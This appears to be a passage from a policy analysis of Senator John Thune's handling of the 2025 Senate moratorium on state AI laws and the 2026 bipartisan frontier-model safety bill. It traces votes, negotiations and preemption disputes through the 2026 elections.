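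*AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* repeats a claim by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, that the 99–1 vote was a way to save face rather than a real vote. The commentary takes this to mean that once support collapsed, Republican leaders chose a show of unity over recording each senator's true position (*AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*). The near-unanimous vote fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that senators saw the count and separately made the same choice. If leaders did arrange it, Thune was presumably involved, but the commentary does not name him. Cruz's request for a voice vote suggests that he, at least, would have preferred no roll call.

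Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against deleting the provision. He had announced on Sunday that he would not seek re-election, after criticising the bill's Medicaid cuts. Some news reports took his vote as support for the moratorium, but according to the commentary, he was voting against all amendments on principle. The roll calls support this, as Tillis voted no on all sixteen recorded questions from roll call 357 to final passage, whichever party had proposed them.

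### What Thune was doing that night

On Monday morning Thune answered a speech by Schumer with one mostly about taxes and Medicaid. While explaining why taxes should be low, he said Republicans believed in moving power "back to State and local governments, which are closer to the people". Opponents of the moratorium had been making much the same argument about AI laws, and the bill Thune was defending still included the moratorium.

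Thune's harder problem was final passage. Paul and Tillis had said they would vote against the bill, so he could lose only one more Republican. Shortly after 3:30 a.m. he walked toward his office with Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who wanted to protect her state from cuts to Medicaid and food stamps. He told reporters he was "still working on" the food-stamp provisions, according to The Washington Times (2025). When the two came out, their expressions suggested the talks were going badly. A reporter asked Thune whether he had to hold the final vote or could withdraw the bill, and he said he would rather not have to think about those options. The vote on the moratorium came within about an hour.

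Thune's side was also negotiating with Johnson, Rick Scott of Florida and Mike Lee of Utah, who wanted deeper spending cuts. After the last amendment on his lists, Thune called for a quorum, a common way to pause Senate business. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina then offered a final package of changes, which gave states with high error rates in their food-stamp payments more time before they had to share the programme's costs. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, called this a reward for bad administration, designed to help Alaska. John Boozman, an Arkansas Republican, replied that several Democratic-led states would benefit too.

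Murkowski voted for the package and then for the bill. Collins joined Paul and Tillis in voting no. The final vote, at about noon on Tuesday, was 50–50, and Vance broke the tie. If Murkowski had also voted no, the bill would have failed. The House accepted the Senate version on 3 July by 218–214 and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy.

### How much responsibility did Thune have?

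The detailed accounts of those three days describe Cruz, Blackburn, Cantwell, Bannon and Davis working on the moratorium, but not Thune. They do not report him pressing senators on AI or brokering the compromise, or quote him on the result. His speech after final passage covered taxes, the military, the border, energy and government waste, but did not mention AI. He may have done more in private, but there is no evidence of it.

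Thune may have let the senators decide. He scheduled a vote on each side's amendment, and there is no sign that he tried to influence either vote. The scheduling is weak evidence of neutrality, though, because he could not have prevented a vote on deletion. It is more telling that he did not put the compromise into a broader amendment, where senators could not have voted on it separately. According to Gross, Politico had reported that this would happen, but Cruz offered the compromise alone. By Tuesday morning, however, this would probably have failed, because Graham's package also passed only on Vance's tie-breaking vote, and Blackburn could have defeated it by herself.

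Thune may also have given up a minor provision to save the bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* reported that deleting the moratorium removed "a major sticking point" for some conservatives. But there is little evidence that the deletion won votes in the Senate. Paul and Collins still voted against the bill, and there is no report that Blackburn or Hawley had made their support depend on the moratorium's removal. The deletion more plausibly helped win over Johnson, who disliked both the moratorium and the bill's cost. In June, Paul had told Privacy Daily that the moratorium would come out only if enough senators told leadership they opposed the underlying bill, but its opponents were able to remove it without such a threat.

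The benefit was clearer in the House because Greene had threatened to vote against the bill. Two more Republican votes against the final version would have tied the vote and defeated the bill. Thune could not have known the exact House count on Monday night, but he knew how close the first House vote had been. Deleting the moratorium made the bill more likely to pass there, and Thune lost little by it, especially while Trump stayed silent.

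Judged by the result, Thune failed to hold a provision he supported. He had left the moratorium in the bill and predicted on 25 June that some version of it would survive, but six days later nothing was left. However, he had never committed himself to the ten-year ban, and it was Cruz who visibly tried to save it. Most likely, Thune was content to keep the moratorium while it had the votes and made little or no effort to rescue it once Blackburn withdrew her support. His own vote to delete it is almost no evidence of his view, since Cruz voted the same way.

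## What has Thune done about overriding state AI laws since?

There is no sign that Thune himself took up the moratorium again after the 99–1 vote. He sounded doubtful when the White House tried to revive it in December 2025. In 2026 he worked with Klobuchar and Cruz on a bill to regulate frontier models, the most capable AI models. A draft would have overridden state laws only on certain risks and replaced them with federal duties for developers. Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026, when Thune was about to lose control of the Senate floor.

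### The attempt to use the defence bill

In late 2025 the White House tried to put a moratorium into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, were behind the proposal, according to giga.law's *White House Plan to Block States' AI Laws Called Likely to Fail* (2025). House Republican leaders supported it, and Trump personally asked Congress for it.

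The defence bill was not a reconciliation bill, so the Byrd rule did not apply and supporters no longer had to tie the moratorium to broadband money. Congress also treats the defence bill as one it must pass every year, so a senator who disliked the moratorium might have accepted it to avoid voting against the military.

Thune doubted that this would be enough. In the first days of December, shortly before negotiators were due to release the NDAA's text, he called the moratorium "controversial" and said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. Asked whether the moratorium would make it into the bill, he said "We'll see", the same answer he had given in May about the House ban and the Byrd rule. He also said he thought the White House was working with members of both chambers on "something that works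 but preserves states' rights".

In that last remark, Thune was describing what he thought the White House was trying to do, not setting his own condition for supporting a moratorium. He did at least acknowledge the objection that seventeen Republican governors had raised with him in June, which he had not done in the remarks Axios published that month.

By 3 December, people familiar with the Cruz–Scalise proposal were calling it "a long shot" and "dead". Republicans left it out of the defence bill. *AI regulation delays plague Congress* (Everett, 2025) attributed the failure to the split among Republicans. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against the moratorium, credited a wider movement of state lawmakers, parents, unions and faith leaders (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). Both explanations can be true, since the outside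 pressure worked partly by keeping Republicans divided. Thune's doubts probably reflected the state of the negotiations more than they influenced it.

### Trump's executive order

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states whose AI laws it judged too burdensome, which revived part of Cruz's approach from June. The order asked White House advisers to draft a federal law to preempt state ones.

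Several Republican senators had already said they would prefer Congress to act. Hawley told Everett that Congress should not pass a moratorium but "should be doing something". Rounds thought that states were regulating AI because Congress had been slow, and that the work belonged "at the congressional level".

### Why the next attempt needed Democrats

A bill that mainly regulates AI companies can't go through reconciliation, because any effect on the budget would be incidental to the policy. So it needs the usual 60 votes. With 53 Republicans, Thune had to win over at least seven members of the Democratic caucus, and more if Republicans such as Hawley and Paul still refused to override state law.

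Thune could have tried to lower the 60-vote threshold by changing Senate practice, but he had spent much of 2025 defending the filibuster. The White House also accepted that a bill needed Democratic votes. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in March 2026 that the administration had to find a bipartisan bill "that can pass both houses of Congress" (Mueller, 2026, *White House doubles down on AI bill*).

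Democrats opposed the White House's framework, but Cantwell did not rule out a deal. In a statement published in AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026), she said she was "committed" to developing a federal standard that gave people "genuine assurance that AI is safe to use". A federal law that replaced some state rules was therefore at least open to negotiation, while a moratorium without federal rules had very little chance of winning the seven Democratic votes it needed.

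### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

Thune already had a bipartisan bill to build on, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which he and Klobuchar had introduced in November 2023, when Democrats held the Senate. It would have required companies to assess and report the risks of their most consequential AI systems and certify that those systems met federal standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, would have had a role in this.

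The bill cleared the Commerce Committee in 2024 but got no further. According to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, Cantwell later said that it and several other AI bills "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the session between an election and the start of the new Congress. Cruz had opposed the bill, according to GovTech.

Coverage of the 2023 bill focused on certification and NIST, not preemption. The bill may still have contained a clause that would have displaced state rules, but it clearly differed from the moratorium because it created obligations for AI companies rather than removing them.

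The 2026 version kept that approach and focused on frontier models. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) cites aides who said it built on the bill that had cleared committee. *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reports its main requirements: developers would be responsible for reducing their models' risks, and would have to report serious risks and produce plans for dealing with them. Testing a model before release would be voluntary.

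Klobuchar said on 30 July 2026 that she and Thune would advance the bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). By early September, Cruz was working on it with them. He had cancelled a pre-recess committee markup to concentrate on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His warning alarmed many in Congress. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people following the talks saw the three senators' bill as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week.

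### Would Thune's bill override state laws?

The best evidence that the measure would override state laws is a Reuters report of 11 September, which Stan's article summarised. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) cited two Senate aides who said that part of the measure would block states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. One aide gave the example of someone using an AI system to design nuclear or biological weapons.

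The rest of the draft was stricter than the phrase "light touch" suggests. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Rozen (2026) added in a follow-up three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Negotiators were still debating all of these provisions.

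The draft was almost certainly a version of Thune's bill. Rozen named Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar as the senators discussing it. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with the other two on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which matches the aide's example. Roll Call described Cruz as working on the Thune–Klobuchar bill.

It is much less clear that Thune himself wanted the override. His spokesperson declined to comment on the negotiations, and the sources for the clause were anonymous. When Thune described the bill to Kight twelve days after the first Reuters report, the published account did not mention state law, a power to block releases or government auditors. The negotiators may have dropped or softened those parts by then, or Thune may have talked only about the parts he cared about most. Cruz had a longer public record of seeking preemption, so the clause could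 have been his condition for supporting a bill he had once opposed, but this is a guess.

The override in the 2026 draft was far narrower than the moratorium, which would have reached even software used in hiring and housing. The draft covered certain dangers from the most advanced models. Its most likely targets were laws like California's SB 53 of 2025, which requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. South Dakota's law on election deepfakes would probably have been safe, because deepfakes are very different from dangers like biological weapons. The effect on other state laws depended on how the draft defined those dangers, and the senators had published no text.

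In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a broader override. Their bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years and require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Roll Call reported that the preemption had made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats. Any Senate bill would also have needed to pass the House, so Thune might have faced pressure to widen the override for House Republicans while trying to keep the support of Senate Democrats.

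### Thune's statements in September 2026

Thune returned from the summer recess on 14 September and told reporters that "Congress has a job to do" on AI. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that he saw "potential consequential risks" and said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me". He still wanted the "light touch" he had called for in June 2025, and he thought some people were always describing the worst case. He also said that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without harming the country's position in the AI race.

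This put him at odds with Trump, who had called the alarm over AI a "hoax". That same Monday, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said existing powers over AI companies were adequate, which Rozen took as a hint that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules.

Thune played down the disagreement. He told Kight on 23 September that he had spoken privately with Trump a few weeks earlier and that the president was "not really dug in". Thune thought Trump was reacting to public "paranoia and noise" and would prefer companies to work out their own safeguards. Thune himself said, "I do think that the threats are real." Nobody else has confirmed his account of the conversation, and he had an obvious reason to suggest that Trump might change his mind, because he was trying to recruit co-sponsors. But it was unusual for Thune to contradict Trump's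 public position so directly, and he had said nothing comparable during the fight over the moratorium.

Thune did not discuss state laws in any of these published remarks. In September 2026 he argued for federal legislation because of the dangers of AI, whereas supporters of the moratorium had argued that it would spare companies from conflicting rules.

### Testing, rulemaking and the stall

In the same interview, Thune named two main disagreements with Democrats. They wanted the law to require testing before a model's release, while his text left testing voluntary. Klobuchar, his partner on the bill, had said publicly that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Cantwell also wanted the Commerce Department to be able to write binding regulations without going back to Congress each time, which Thune worried would give the executive branch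 too much power.

His objection to rulemaking is hard to reconcile with his admission in June 2025 that Congress would have to keep adjusting its AI policies, since rulemaking is the usual way to keep a law current when Congress is slow. But broad rulemaking authority would let a future administration impose much heavier rules than Thune had voted for, and he would then need another act of Congress to undo them.

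Preemption was tied to both disputes. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call. Mandatory testing and rulemaking were the main provisions that would have strengthened that standard. Thune could probably have won a broader override by accepting a stricter federal law, but he would have risked losing Republican support and perhaps Trump's signature.

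The senators also had little time. Before the elections of 3 November, the House had one week in session and the Senate had about three. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* on 11 September that senators disagreed over how far the bill should go. Four days later Thune called the bill the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* on 16 September that the chance to act before the elections had essentially gone.

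Other senators tried to bypass the talks. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, which would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme for advanced AI, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

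*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated" by the lack of bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. On the same day, Trump and leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models. The accord was closer to what Thune had described as Trump's preference than to Thune's bill, and it gave Republicans who disliked legislation another reason to wait.

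The talks apparently recovered somewhat in October. The three senators came close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which summarizes reporting by Punchbowl News. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions (court orders to stop an activity). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed the bill with Thune by phone in September. It is unclear from the summary whether preemption was part of the October dispute.

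### After the 2026 elections

Republicans lost their Senate majority in November. Republican senators re-elected Thune as their leader on 10 November, and he becomes minority leader when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The lame-duck session was therefore his last chance to schedule a vote on his own bill. By early December there was no sign that he and Klobuchar had reintroduced it or that the Senate had otherwise acted on preemption. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress begins.

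As minority leader, Thune will no longer decide what reaches the floor, but Democrats will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster. If he keeps Republicans united, he can block a federal AI law that doesn't override state laws, but he can't make the Senate vote on one that does.

Trump's veto gives Republicans more leverage. Members of the new Congress want heavier regulation, but their bills will have to get past a president who prefers a light touch, as *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) pointed out for the libertarian Cato Institute. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many more Republican votes to do that than to end a filibuster.

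In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the differences between state laws to outlast the elections but thought a federal standard was possible. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. If she keeps to her September position, she won't agree to override any state law until Republicans accept a stronger federal standard than Thune was offering.
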